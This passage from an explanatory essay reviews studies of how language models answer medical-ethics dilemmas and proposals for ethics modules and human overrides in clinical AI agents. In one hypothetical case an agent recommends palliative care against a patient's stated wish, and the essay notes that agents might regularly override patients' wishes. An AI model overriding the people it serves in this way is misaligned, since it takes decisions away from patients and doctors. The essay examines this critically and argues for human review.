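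The five models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that they all answered. Llama-3-8B, a small older model, gave the only different answer in 13 of these, so the other four disagreed among themselves in 14. The models were no more likely to agree on dilemmas that the researchers had rated easy, though the groups of dilemmas were small.

Models that all give the same answer can also give different reasons for it. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the reasons in 7 cases where every model had answered "no", and found materially different justifications in 2 of them. A hospital that only counted the models' answers would miss this, and might apply the same answer to a new case where only some of the reasons hold. The researchers did not define correct answers, so their study measures only how much the models agree.

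In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) compared three models with doctors. They wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and used the majority answer of five physicians as the standard. At first, ChatGPT-4o matched that answer in 27 cases, Llama 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22. After the researchers revised their prompts, the models matched it in 39, 40 and 38 cases respectively, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0–0.32 to 0.73–0.82.

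The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers revised the prompts using the same 44 cases. One case asked whether a surgeon could perform a non-urgent operation on Rachel, a nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her to hospital with a broken elbow. Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because her parents had to consent. The new wording mentions consent, which is the issue Gemini had missed. A hospital could automate a question about consent before every operation on a child, but it would need a different question for each kind of ethical problem.

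The majority view of five physicians is also not the same as the conclusion of an ethics committee, whose members discuss a case and can change their minds. None of these three experiments used a committee as its standard. Mitsuyama and colleagues cite a study by Balas and colleagues in which six ethicists assessed GPT-4's answers to eight complex cases and found limits in how it handled nuance and context.

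Models also have trouble applying principles that someone else has chosen. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about reproductive ethics under Chinese regulations. All the models were poor at citing the rules behind their answers, and a reviewer would need those rules to check the answers. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models were not safe to give such advice on their own.

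*CardioBench* (2026), a test of AI models on heart care, reports that models averaged only 17.3% on five-option ethics questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The scenarios may be difficult, but the answer key may also be wrong, and the researchers want experts to check each question before anyone draws strong conclusions. In an arithmetic test, it would rarely be this unclear whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

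### Ethics modules, preference profiles and human overrides

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes building ethical review into the agents themselves. Its hypothetical patient is a 67-year-old with pancreatic cancer that has spread. Two courses of treatment have failed, and the patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. The agent predicts that a third course would add little life and cause serious side effects, so it recommends palliative care. A third course would respect the patient's wishes but might hasten the patient's death.

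Under the proposal, the agent would have to consult an ethical reasoning module before acting. The module could be part of the agent or a separate program, and a regulator would have to approve it. It would review the decision, discuss it with the agent and record the ethical trade-offs they considered. An ethics committee could later read that record and might notice, for example, if the agent regularly overrode patients' wishes.

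Like other written reasons, the record might leave out what led to the recommendation. Bisson and colleagues also want the discussion to minimise ethical tension. A committee might prefer to have the tension shown, because if the two programs reach agreement, a doctor may never learn that the patient's wishes and safety were in conflict. It would be safer for the module to report the conflict and leave it unresolved, because otherwise whoever built the module will have chosen how to weigh the principles.

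The proposal also includes preference profiles, which would combine a patient's advance directives (instructions for future care), a survey of values and an optional questionnaire about ethical views. Bisson and colleagues want the profile to change with the patient's circumstances. This partly answers the objection that no form could have anticipated Alice's wish to live until her granddaughter's birth. But a profile that records a wish for aggressive treatment doesn't show whether the patient understood the side effects, or how much harm a doctor may risk to respect that wish.

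Supplying a preference also does not ensure that it will affect the recommendation. In a further test with three models, Chandak and colleagues reversed the ethically important content of each case. The models changed their answers only 23% of the time on average, compared with 3% when asked the original question again. Some of the unchanged answers may have been right because other considerations were strong enough to justify them. A hospital could run the same test on its own agent by reversing one preference at a time and asking doctors to review the recommendations that stayed the same.

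Profiles are most useful when a decision mainly affects one person. They would not help decide who gets the kidney, since Tom and Ruth both want it.

Finally, a practitioner, patient or representative could reject the agent's decision, and the agent would have to involve a person when an action was especially risky or irreversible. These conditions would lead to human review of a third course of chemotherapy. They might not lead to review of a recommendation for palliative care, which involves no dangerous procedure but goes directly against what the patient asked for. A hospital should therefore require human review whenever a recommendation conflicts with a patient's recorded wish. Software could often detect such a conflict if the wish is specific enough.

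Bisson and colleagues report no test of any of their six interventions. Two of the six would test agents, one through a shared collection of ethical scenarios and the other through supervised trials in real clinics. Another would give ethics committees the tools and training to review agents' decisions. The collection would need either agreed answers, which *CardioBench* shows are hard to establish, or measures that do not depend on them, such as consistency. Trials in clinics could show whether doctors notice more conflicts with the module than without it, which seems the most useful thing to find out first.

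### Reasons that people with different values can accept

A hospital that sets w has to defend its choice to patients who would have chosen differently. Rawls developed the idea of public reason, which requires people who exercise power over others to give reasons that those with different values can accept. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) discusses Maclure's argument that this requirement rules out opaque AI in medicine. Maclure thinks that people have a right to know why an institution made a decision that affects their vital interests, and that the institution cannot tell them if nobody can explain its system.

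Da Silva replies that public reason requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and has never required full knowledge of how medical tools work. Research ethics boards and medical device regulators can provide both the reasons and the opportunities by demanding evidence that a tool is safe and effective before anyone may use it.

This is a good answer to the question of whether a hospital may use an opaque system to forecast survival, but it does not settle Tom's place in the queue. A regulator's approval may justify relying on the forecast that he would gain 14 years, but the hospital still owes him a reason for the weight it gives to Ruth's five years of waiting.

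Philosophers disagree about whether public reason requires the hospital to have a single justification that all reasonable people could accept. Some think it is enough for each person to have some good reason to accept the rule, even if their reasons differ. For example, if the hospital puts children ahead of adults, people who want to save the most years of life can support this because children usually have the most to gain. People who care more about fairness can support it because children have had the least time to live.

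The looser view makes it easier to agree on a rule, but the disagreement can return in an unusual case. For example, a ten-year-old with another illness might live only three more years with a new kidney. People who supported the rule because it saved the most years would no longer have a reason to put her first, but those who supported it for fairness still would. A check that only applied the rule would put her first without showing that the rule's supporters now disagreed. If the hospital had recorded both reasons alongside the rule, software could flag cases where one no longer held, and the committee could decide whether to make an exception.

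Alice's reason for choosing chemotherapy only had to make sense to her, but the kidney rule has to be acceptable even to the people it disadvantages. Tom may never agree that time spent waiting should count for so much, but he has less to complain about if he could argue against the rule before the hospital adopted it and the hospital applies it to everyone in the queue.
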